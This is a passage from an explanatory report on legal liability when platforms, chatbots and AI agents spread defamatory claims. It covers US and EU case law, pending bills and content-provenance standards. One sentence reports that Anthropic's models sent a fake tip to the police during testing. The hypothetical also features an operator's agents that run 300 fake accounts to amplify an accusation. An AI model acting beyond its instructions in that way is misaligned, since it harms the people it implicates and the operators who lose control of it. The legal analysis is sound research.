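In May the plaintiffs asked for a rehearing before eleven of the circuit's judges, who could overturn the earlier decisions (MediaPost, *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*). Meta opposed the request in June (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). On 3 November a different panel cited the April decision without mentioning a rehearing, which suggests the court had not granted one by then.

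### Aiding a wrong and causing it

A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 still has to show that the platform did something unlawful. The plaintiff can argue that the platform aided the wrongdoer, but the Supreme Court made that difficult in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). An Islamic State gunman had killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub, and one victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American antiterrorism law. The family said that the companies knew the group used their services, and that their recommenders had helped it find supporters.

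The court unanimously rejected the claim. Aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrongdoing, and the companies had treated the Islamic State much as they treated everyone else. Their recommenders matched any content with any user likely to be interested. Knowing in general that terrorists were among the users was not enough to make the companies liable, and neither was failing to remove them. The court did not rule out liability for a platform that deliberately gave a terrorist group special help.

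Under *Taamneh*, the shopkeeper has few arguments. The recommender treated the accusation the same way it treated the photograph of the summer fair, and the platform did not want anyone to burn down his shop. Because he complained, the platform knew about the specific post, whereas the Istanbul family could not show specific knowledge of the attack. But he would still have to show that the platform's failure to act amounted to participation.

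He could argue instead that the platform was negligent, as the families of people murdered at a Buffalo supermarket did in *Patterson v. Meta*. In 2022 Payton Gendron, a white 18-year-old who had absorbed racist conspiracy theories online, killed ten Black people there. The families said social media companies had designed their platforms to promote extreme content and encourage compulsive use. In July 2025 an intermediate New York court dismissed the claims. It held that recommending content was a form of publishing, which Section 230 protects, and an editorial decision, which the First Amendment protects, according to Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect* (2025).

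New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, upheld the dismissal by four votes to three on 23 November 2026 (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). But it gave a different reason for Meta, Alphabet and Reddit, holding that Gendron's crime was too extraordinary to be a foreseeable result of how the companies had designed their platforms. It did not decide whether Section 230 protected them.

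In *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman notes that the unsigned majority opinion is only six paragraphs long and that a footnote limits it to cases in which the platform's addictive features harmed the attacker rather than the plaintiff. Judge Caitlin Halligan, who supplied the fourth vote, noted that Gendron had planned the attack carefully. She also worried that a mere correlation between using social media and committing a harmful act could expose platforms to very broad liability.

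However, Halligan agreed with the three dissenters that the families had properly alleged that the companies designed addictive products, so four of the seven judges accepted that part of the case. A New York teenager who sued over her own addiction would have a much better chance than the Buffalo families did.

The shopkeeper's case falls between the two. It is easier to foresee that naming an alleged robber will draw an angry crowd than that an addictive feed will lead to a planned massacre, so a court might not treat the fire as extraordinary. The damage to his reputation is even easier to link to the platform, because no criminal had to intervene. But a claim for that damage is a defamation claim over the resident's words, the kind of claim Section 230 most clearly bars.

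### The route through defective design

Some plaintiffs avoid the problem by suing over a feature that would be dangerous whatever other users posted. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of young men who died in a car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, saying it encouraged people to drive recklessly for a good picture. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because it did not depend on anyone else's content.

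Lawyers for thousands of young people have since applied this idea to social media addiction. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the first such case to reach a verdict in Los Angeles, a young woman said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this damaged her mental health. In 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable, and the award came to $6 million (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta argued that Section 230 should protect the company because she was addicted to other people's content rather than to the platforms (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

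Meta's argument has some force, since nobody would scroll for hours through an empty feed. But nobody would keep playing a slot machine without prizes either, and a casino could still be at fault for how the machine delivers them. One way to separate harm caused by design from harm caused by content is to imagine replacing every post with a harmless one. A girl who stayed up all night watching videos would still lose sleep if they were all of kittens, which points to the design. The shopkeeper's loss came from the content, because it would not have happened if the recommender had promoted the photograph of the fair instead of the accusation.

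For this reason, design claims suit people harmed by the platform itself better than the targets of amplified content. The shopkeeper could make a good engineering argument that the real defect was a recommender that 300 fake accounts could fool, and that the platform could fix it without reading any posts. But under the Rohingya decision his claim would probably still fail, because his injury came from what the post said.

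A plaintiff would do better to complain about a broken reporting tool than about recommendations. In the Ninth Circuit case *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc.* (2026), a victim of sex trafficking sued Meta over Instagram. The court held that Section 230 barred her claims that Instagram had recommended connections between traffickers and vulnerable people and had failed to verify users' ages. But her claim that it lacked an adequate way to report trafficking survived, because Meta could improve its reporting system without necessarily having to monitor posts. The decision is not a binding precedent, though it applies one from 2025.

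The Rohingya plaintiffs had made a similar complaint about the missing Burmese reporting tool, and it might have been the strongest part of their case. But they mentioned it only once in their opening brief and did not defend it against Meta's Section 230 argument, so the court treated it as forfeited.

Courts are still deciding how far platforms can be held liable for their design. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit allowed thousands of addiction lawsuits to continue, days after a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a mental health fund for teenagers (CNA's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits*, 2026). In November a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

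The August ruling held that Meta could not immediately appeal a lower court's denial of immunity, without deciding whether Section 230 covered the addiction claims. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that platforms will now have to fight long and expensive cases even if they eventually win. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) makes a similar complaint. Such a case may be too expensive for a volunteer who runs a local forum, even though Meta can afford it.

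### Europe's hosting exemption

EU law protects platforms through a hosting exemption, now in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act. A company that stores information for its users isn't liable for illegal content if it doesn't know about the content and acts quickly to remove or block it once it finds out. For a damages claim, awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent counts as knowledge. Companies have no general duty to monitor what users post.

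A company can also lose the exemption by taking an active role that gives it knowledge of, or control over, the content. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice said that eBay would play such a role if it helped sellers improve the presentation of their offers or promoted those offers. But in a 2021 case about YouTube, the court held that automatically recommending videos based on a user's profile or preferences does not by itself show specific knowledge of illegal content. The preamble to the Digital Services Act repeats this.

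European courts therefore treat automatic ranking roughly as *Force* did, but they treat complaints very differently from *Zeran*. A report gives a platform knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful company to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The shopkeeper's word alone might not be enough, since the platform couldn't tell whether he or the resident was right. A police statement clearing him would make his report much stronger. Even if the platform lost the exemption, it would not automatically be liable, because national law decides whether it owes him anything.

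He could also seek the removal of the 300 copies. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), the Court of Justice allowed national courts to order a platform to remove posts identical to one they had found unlawful, whoever had posted them. Courts can also order the removal of equivalent posts, provided that the platform doesn't have to make its own assessment of them. An order against the resident's post could therefore cover the copies posted by the operator's accounts before anyone knew who ran them.

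Data protection law may go further. In *Russmedia* (2025), someone had posted a false advertisement on a Romanian website that presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The website deleted it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The Court of Justice held that the hosting exemption did not excuse the website from its duties under data protection law. These included checking before publication whether advertisements contained sensitive personal data and whether the advertiser was the person described. If courts apply this ruling to ordinary social media posts, some platforms could be liable before anyone complains.

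### A duty about the whole system

Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, also have duties that do not depend on any particular post. Article 34 requires them to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks arising from their design and use, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. They must consider how their recommenders affect these risks, and how people might manipulate the service with fake or automated accounts. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, which can include changing the recommender. The European Commission can fine a company that fails to comply up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

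The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024, eleven days after Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election. It is examining whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced the risks to elections posed by its recommender, especially through coordinated manipulation, and by its handling of political advertising and paid political content. In 2026 Romania Insider reported that the investigation was still open. The Commission can accept binding commitments from TikTok, find an infringement or close the case.

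To find an infringement, the Commission would have to show that TikTok had not taken adequate precautions, which a platform can fail to do even if no attack comes. It would not have to prove that Russia ran the campaign for Călin Georgescu or that the campaign changed the result. This helps in a case like Romania's, where the evidence about sponsors is disputed. But two years is a long time for voters to wait, and "reasonable" is a vague standard for precautions.

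In a separate case, the Commission reached the preliminary view in February 2026 that TikTok's addictive design broke the same law, citing features such as infinite scrolling, automatic playback and highly personalised recommendations. The complaint resembles K.G.M.'s, but the Commission can demand a change for all European users, while the Los Angeles jury could only award her money.

The shopkeeper would benefit from such an order only if it came before the fire. The Digital Services Act lets users seek compensation for losses that a platform causes by breaching its duties, but he would again have to prove that a better recommender would have prevented the attack. The table compares his position under the two systems, assuming that the platform is large enough for the EU's risk duties to apply.

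| His complaint | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The platform left the post up after he reported it | Section 230 bars a defamation claim | The platform may lose its exemption if his report made the illegality clear |
| The recommender showed the post to strangers | Section 230 bars the claim in the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits, but may not in the Third | Automatic ranking alone does not remove the exemption |
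| The reporting tool did not work | The claim may proceed in the Ninth Circuit | The platform has a legal duty to provide an easy way to report illegal content |
| Fake accounts could easily fool the recommender | Section 230 probably bars the claim in the Ninth Circuit | The Commission can investigate and fine the platform |

### Whether to remove immunity from amplification

Several American politicians have proposed keeping Section 230 immunity for hosting content but removing it for at least some amplification. A 2020 bill by Representatives Tom Malinowski and Anna Eshoo would have done this for large platforms whose algorithms promoted content involved in terrorism or civil rights violations. In 2025 Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly proposed requiring platforms to prevent foreseeable bodily injury from their recommenders, with an exception for chronological feeds.

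Supporters can point out that nobody has a right to a recommendation, and that the resident's post would stay on her page even if the platform stopped promoting it. The platform also earns money from the extra views and is the only party that can change the ranking, so liability would give the company best placed to prevent the harm an incentive to do so.

Daphne Keller argues that platforms would respond to liability by suppressing lawful speech. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a platform earns an average of $50 by recommending a post that accuses somebody of wrongdoing, and one in a hundred such posts leads to a lawsuit that costs $20,000. Lawsuits would then cost an average of $200 per post, so the platform would lose money by recommending them. Paying somebody $100 to check each post would also cost more than the post earns. The platform would therefore stop recommending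 such posts altogether, although 99% of them would never have led to a lawsuit and some would have been true accusations against powerful people.

The effects of a 2018 law support this prediction. Congress removed part of Section 230's protection for content connected with prostitution and sex trafficking. Within days Craigslist, a classified advertising site, closed its entire personals section, although most people using it were doing nothing illegal. The law also created a new crime, so a civil rule about recommendations might have a milder effect.

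Keller argues that Congress couldn't avoid the First Amendment by regulating reach instead of publication, because American constitutional law treats a burden on speech much like a ban. This is a response to the common argument that demoting a post is not censoring it. Demotion is also a substantial burden, since a lawful post could lose most of its audience, as happened to posts that Facebook demoted after fact-checks.

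Platforms also use ranking to push down spam and falsehoods. A law that created a risk of liability for ranked feeds but not chronological ones would encourage platforms to give up ranking. It would also help the operator, whose 300 accounts could crowd a chronological feed.

The Knight First Amendment Institute made a narrower proposal to the New York court in its brief in *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Knight Institute, 2026). It would keep immunity for recommenders unless the platform contributes to the illegality "beyond the mere amplification of speech". Platforms could still be held liable for design and engineering decisions that can be separated from publishing. This would protect lawful speakers well and still allow cases like *K.G.M.*, but it would not help someone whose only complaint is that a recommender gave a lie a much larger audience.

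A rule based on notice could help the shopkeeper more. Congress could keep the immunity for hosting and automatic ranking, and remove it only if a platform kept recommending a post to strangers after a specific and credible complaint. The platform would not have to check every post in advance, and it could respond to a complaint without deleting anything. But the rule would raise the same problem that worried the judges in *Zeran*. If the shopkeeper really had robbed his neighbour, he could send the same complaint, and a cautious platform would stop recommending a true warning.

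## Who is liable when a chatbot or an AI agent passes on someone else's claim?

A recommender shows people the resident's own post. But the chatbot in the shopkeeper's town wrote a new sentence accusing him of robbery, and the operator's agents republished the resident's words from accounts the operator controlled. Defamation law has rules for people who repeat what others say. Courts are beginning to apply defamation law to AI systems, though mostly in cases where the system made the claim up.

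### Repeaters and distributors

Under the common law of England and the United States, anyone who repeats a defamatory statement is liable as if they had made it, even if they name the source. A newspaper that prints "a resident says the shopkeeper robbed her neighbour" can't defend the story as true unless it proves that the shopkeeper committed the robbery, not just that the resident said so. The rule exists because repeating a rumour can do as much damage as starting it, and more if the person repeating it is better known than the source.

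The main exception lets people give a fair and accurate report of court proceedings and official records. If the police had charged the shopkeeper, a newspaper could report the charge even if he was innocent.

American law also requires fault. Since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a private person such as the shopkeeper has generally had to show at least negligence. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

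Distributors such as bookshops are liable only if they knew or had reason to know that an item was defamatory. This lighter rule exists because they can't read everything they stock and don't alter it. A bookseller who keeps selling a book after a well-supported complaint loses this excuse.

### Quotation, paraphrase and summary

A chatbot company resembles a bookseller in that none of its staff read an answer before the user does. But the company built the software that composes the answer, whereas a bookseller only sells what an author wrote. The distributor rule therefore fits a chatbot that displays a passage word for word, and fits less well the more the model rewrites the passage.

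In the United States, Section 230 could displace both rules, but only for information that someone else provided. A company that is responsible even "in part" for creating the information counts as a provider of it. However, the law expressly covers suppliers of tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and a summary is a kind of digest. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond this and has no protection. His remark was not a ruling, and a summary is usually much closer to its sources than a poem is.

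In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit made a distinction that would suit chatbots. The court said that a website keeps its immunity if it corrects the spelling of a user's message, but loses it if it deletes the "not" from "did not steal the artwork", because that edit creates the libel. By that test, a chatbot company is probably immune for an exact quotation. It might be immune for a paraphrase that keeps the accusation the same, although a court could object that the company's model chose every word. It probably isn't immune for a summary that leaves out a witness's doubts, because the model made the accusation sound more certain.

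Section 230 would then reverse the repetition rule. The more faithfully a chatbot repeated a lie, the better the company's defence would be.

### American lawsuits

*Walters v. OpenAI* arose after the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that the group had accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money, though the lawsuit did not mention him. Riehl soon established that the answer was false and never published it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because ChatGPT's warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact.

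Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, first sued Meta over its chatbot's false claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, but he dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). His suit against Google lists 22 statements its AI tools allegedly generated between August and October 2025, including that he had a criminal record and had committed sexual assault. He says the tools invented both the claims and the sources for them.

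Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July 2026. Google had relied on *Walters*, but Adams pointed out that the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. She could not yet tell which warnings Google's users had seen. Delaware law also doesn't require a plaintiff to show that anyone believed the statement.

Both sides treat Starbuck as a public figure, so he has to prove actual malice. Part of his evidence is output in which Google's AI allegedly described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him and said it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams called the bias theory sensational but declined to rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence. The output is weak evidence because a chatbot that makes up crimes could also make up these claims, and chatbots don't normally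 have access to other users' conversations. Starbuck's better evidence is two letters that Google's legal department received before any of the 22 statements appeared. If the letters identified the same falsehoods and the responsible staff ignored them, Google would have known the statements were false. Google did not seek dismissal under Section 230, so the ruling doesn't show whether that law protects a chatbot.

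Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have a stronger case. It says Google's AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and cited pages that did not contain that claim. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) notes that the company appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of actual losses, unlike some earlier plaintiffs. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court.

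### The German rulings

German courts have gone further. In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a claim it had made in a post on X, that Campact, a campaigning association, lived on taxpayers' money. In its order, LG Hamburg (2025) held that xAI had at least adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on Grok's account. The court added that users would give Grok's statements particular weight because the chatbot describes them as based on facts.

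The most detailed judgment came from the regional court in Munich on 28 May 2026. Two related publishing companies had found that searching for their online shop with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box suggested, produced an AI Overview that answered "yes" and described subscription traps. The overview's main source was a law firm's warning about a different business. The publishers complained on 2 February, but a search eight days later produced much the same text.

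LG München I (2026) treated the overview as Google's own statement because Google's AI had answered the question in its own words, added advice and, most importantly, made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The court therefore denied Google the EU's hosting exemption and the lighter duties that German courts give search engines. It also rejected the argument that users could check the links, because publishers are already liable for a misleading front page even if the article inside corrects it. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management.

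Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, reads this and other German decisions as a sign that any company using an AI system now "owns what that system says". One of those decisions, from the higher regional court in Hamm, may go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. But his conclusion is too broad for cases where the AI repeats someone else's claim. The Munich court worried that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, since no website had made the accusation. Someone in the shopkeeper's position can sue the person who made the claim. The Hamburg reasoning applies more easily to repeated claims, because a company can adopt another person's claim just as it can adopt one its chatbot invented.

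| Case | What the AI system said | Invented or repeated | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | A radio host had embezzled money | Invented | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | The attorney general was suing the company | Allegedly invented | Returned to state court in January 2026 |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* | He took part in the Capitol attack | Apparently invented | Dropped |
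| *Starbuck v. Google* | He had committed serious crimes | Allegedly invented | Judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026 |
| *Campact v. xAI* | Taxpayers funded the association | Invented, according to Vetrugno | Temporary injunction in September 2025 |
| Munich publishers v. Google | The publishers ran scams | Mixed: a real warning, attached to the wrong firms | Temporary injunction in May 2026; Google announced an appeal |

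None of these cases clearly involves amplification. The chatbots that repeated the false accusation against James Talarico came closer, because someone else had made the accusation. But he is a public figure, and he would struggle to prove that Google or Microsoft knew within a day that the video was fake.

A private person would only have to show negligence. A court might then ask whether the company had taken an affordable precaution, such as having the chatbot flag thinly sourced topics, as Jessica Brandt has proposed. This would be fairer than asking whether the answer was true, because a chatbot can count independent sources even when it can't establish the facts.

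### Agents as employees or tools

Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that this rule applies only when the employee has committed a legal wrong. Software has no legal duties to breach, so a company that uses an AI agent in place of an employee is not liable under this rule. LawAI suggests that the rule could apply if AI agents had legal duties of their own.

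For now, courts can treat an agent as a tool and look for fault in the person using it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this, found the airline negligent and ordered it to compensate him.

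Treating the agent as a tool works well when a person gives it an exact order. Someone who tells an agent to repost an accusation has published it, just as if they had reposted it themselves. If the person only set a goal, the question is whether they were negligent. A court could ask whether they should have expected the agent to accuse real people, whether they limited what it could post, and whether anyone checked its posts.

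Proving negligence is not always enough to win a claim. Suppose an agent whose goal is to make people angry about crime reposts a false accusation against the town's mayor. The mayor is a public figure and has to prove actual malice, but the operator may never have seen the post. In *Starbuck*, Adams noted that when the defendant is an organisation, the plaintiff must trace the necessary state of mind to the people responsible for the publication. With an agent, there may be no such person. An operator who deliberately avoided looking at the agent's posts might still count as reckless.

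Criminal law has the same weakness. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, notes that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent. She also reports law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that existing law may leave nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it.

### Laws and bills on agents

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create a new kind of liability, and defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care or could not have foreseen the harm.

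The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but members of Congress doubt that existing law is enough. All of the following are still proposals:

- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes it as a way to make it easier for third parties to sue developers.
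- The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).
- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.
- The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would make developers liable for harm their systems cause. A business or person using a system would be liable if they substantially modified it or intentionally misused it, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. Foreign developers would have to name somebody in the United States who could receive legal papers.
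- Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would allow claims against developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, and would override state AI rules, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

Trahan's draft and the one in the SAFE AI Act address agents that do something nobody asked for. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's models did this during testing, when they sent a fake tip to the police. But an agent in an influence operation usually does what its operator wants, so a law about unintended actions might not apply. Strict liability would cover more cases, but it would also make developers liable for misuse they could not prevent. Developers might then stop letting people download their models, including the many who use them honestly.

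The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left and the case for trying again. A new EU directive on defective products covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it wouldn't help the shopkeeper much. It doesn't cover damage to reputation or to property used only for business, such as his windows and stock.

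### The chatbot and the agents in the shopkeeper's town

The shopkeeper's claim against the chatbot company is stronger than Walters's in one way. Riehl realised that ChatGPT's answer was wrong, while the man who asked about the shopkeeper was ready to believe it. One reader is enough for defamation. Because the shopkeeper is a private person, he would need to show only negligence, and he could argue that the chatbot should have detected that everything it found came from one post.

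The company would reply that the resident made the accusation. Her post stated flatly that the shopkeeper was the robber, so the chatbot added no certainty, and an American court might well decide that Section 230 applies. If the chatbot had added that he had a criminal record, that defence would not cover the addition. A German court would be more likely to treat the whole answer as the company's own statement, and could order the company not to repeat it even without finding that anyone had been careless. But the shopkeeper could hardly have asked for such an order before the fire, because he didn't know what the chatbot was telling people.

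The operator seems the easiest defendant under the common law, which makes him liable as if he had written the defamatory statement himself, because he ordered 300 accounts to repeat it without checking it. But Section 230 may protect him, since it covers users of online services as well as the companies that provide them. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's Supreme Court held that a woman was immune even though she had posted someone else's article accusing a doctor of stalking and refused to withdraw it when told it was false. The court admitted that protecting people who deliberately spread defamation had "disturbing implications".

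A court that followed *Barrett* might protect the operator because his agents copied the resident word for word. The shopkeeper could answer that the operator created 300 invented neighbours who seemed to vouch for the accusation. This is a good moral argument, but the defamatory words would still be the resident's. If even one agent had added "I saw him do it too", the operator would have no immunity for that sentence.

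If the operator gave his agents only the vague order to make people angry about crime, he would probably still be negligent, since they could hardly have followed it without finding someone to blame. The developer of the downloaded model is much harder to sue under existing law. It had no dealings with the operator and no way to stop him, and a court would probably regard his deliberate misuse as the real cause. Under the AI LEAD Act, the shopkeeper could try to sue the operator for intentional misuse, but would have to find him first. If the operator is abroad under a false name, the only person the shopkeeper can easily sue is the resident, who made an honest mistake and may not be able to pay for the burned shop.

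## Can provenance marks on content show who amplified it?

The shopkeeper would have a better chance of finding the operator if the posts carried a record of who had spread them. Companies and lawmakers have worked for years on provenance marks, which show where an item came from and how it changed. But they designed these marks mainly to show whether a person, a camera or an AI system produced an item, and in this case nobody disputes that the resident wrote her own post.

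### A signed record inside the file

The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Products that follow it attach "content credentials" to a file. Suppose the resident had photographed the robber with a phone that supports the standard. Under the technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the phone would do the following:

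1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the photo, such as which device took it.
2. It computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file's data. Changing one pixel would give a different hash, so the hash ties the record to this photo.
3. It lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature against a certificate that identifies the key's holder.
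4. It packs the assertions, the claim and the signature into a "manifest" and stores that in the file.

If she later cropped the photo, editing software that supports the standard would add a second manifest describing the crop and referring to the first. Anyone with a checking tool could then follow the photo's history.

A valid credential shows that the holder of the signing key signed the statements in it and that nobody has changed the protected parts of the file since. The holder is normally the company that made the phone or software. Naming the photographer requires an optional addition, which Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024) describes. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that the signature can't reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that a scene is what it seems.

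Credentials can still expose a false caption. If the video of the man frightening a baby had carried a signed record of where he filmed it, viewers could have seen that it came from Saudi Arabia and had nothing to do with Palestinians.

Using provenance marks to trace who amplified content assumes that the record is reliable. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that an attacker could replace a credential's timestamp without detection. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone stores a photo's location in a part of the file that the signature doesn't protect, so the researchers could change it, and a checking tool displayed the false location. In another case, someone got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one approved tool still reported the signature as valid while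 another reported it as invalid.

The researchers advise against relying on the standard for journalism or legal evidence yet. Most of its faults are engineering faults that later versions could fix, but even a flawless version would not record who amplified a photo.

### Watermarks in AI output

A watermark is a signal inside the content itself. An image generator can shift pixels imperceptibly in a pattern that matching software detects, and a language model can favour certain words in a pattern that only statistical analysis can detect. A watermark holds less information than a manifest but often survives a screenshot, which a manifest does not. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends combining the two, so that if someone strips the manifest, an identifier in the watermark still leads back to it. Finding a watermark is good evidence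 that a particular generator produced or altered an item, though attackers can sometimes forge one. Failing to find one proves very little, because the operator may have removed it or used a model that never added any. Text watermarks are the weakest, since paraphrasing can destroy them and detectors do badly on short passages, including most social media comments.

### A perfect credential for the accusation

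The resident's accusation was a text post. Content credentials began with media files, though C2PA extended them to plain text documents in version 2.3. If they also worked perfectly for posts, and she had added her name, her credential would confirm that she wrote these words that evening and that nobody had altered them.

None of that information would help to find the operator, even though it would be true. The credential would be the same whether a few friends or 200,000 strangers had seen the post, because showing a post to somebody doesn't change it. His 300 accounts could copy the post with its credential intact. The credential also wouldn't show that the recommender had promoted the post. Someone who passed the post on could add a signed entry to record that, but the operator would have no reason to.

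The credential would help the resident by showing that a real person wrote the accusation, so nobody could reasonably conclude that the operator had invented her. If one of his agents had added "I saw him do it too", the altered text would no longer match her hash, and she could prove that the addition wasn't hers. Credentials are therefore more useful for telling an originator from someone who changes an item than for finding someone who only spreads it.

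Provenance marks might also make amplification more effective. In 2024 YouTube introduced a "captured with a camera" notice for videos with suitable credentials, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024). If the resident had filmed the shopkeeper hurrying home at dusk and posted the clip with her accusation, the notice would be accurate, but a viewer worried about AI fakes might take it as confirmation that the shopkeeper was the robber. An operator who expected this would have a reason to find and boost authentic footage with valid credentials instead of making a fake.

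It is uncertain how many viewers would make this mistake, but the people who build these systems take the risk seriously. Young and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, a founder of C2PA, warn that validated provenance does not prove that content is true, and say that people are generally confused about what such methods can do. Golaszewski and colleagues complain that some of the standard's promoters have added to the confusion by overstating what it does.

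### What platforms do with credentials

Many credentials never reach the viewer. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), journalists generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, checked that it had content credentials and posted it on eight large platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description that users had to click to open.

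In March 2026 Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67 per cent. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images, or 14 per cent.

The Post tested whether viewers could still inspect the credentials, while Indicator counted labels. A platform can read a credential, apply a label and then delete the credential, so these results don't mean that platforms improved from one in eight to two in three within months. Indicator's own audit from October 2025 is a better comparison, and every platform except Instagram had improved since then.

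Some of the failures came from incompatible formats. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, says that Instagram seems to read an older kind of photo tag but not C2PA credentials, while LinkedIn does the opposite. Meta marked its images with the older tag, so LinkedIn missed them. Pinterest read both kinds but couldn't interpret the more complex credentials that Google used.

Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped develop the standard, told Indicator that many platforms read credentials but sometimes use them only internally. A platform that has read a credential identifying a video as AI-generated can't later claim it had no way of knowing, even if its users saw no label.

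### What the labelling laws require

Both the European Union and California changed their rules in 2026. The table shows the main duties after those changes.

| Law | Who has the duty | What they must do | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Developers of generative AI | Put machine-readable marks in synthetic audio, images, video and text | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
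| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Operators, which the Act calls deployers | Disclose deepfakes, and AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act, as amended by SB 1000 | Developers of generative AI that is publicly accessible in California | Put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool to check them | 2 August 2026, with the amendments in force from 30 September |
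| California AI Transparency Act, as amended by AB 2713 | Platforms with more than 2 million monthly users | Detect and display provenance data, and not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 |

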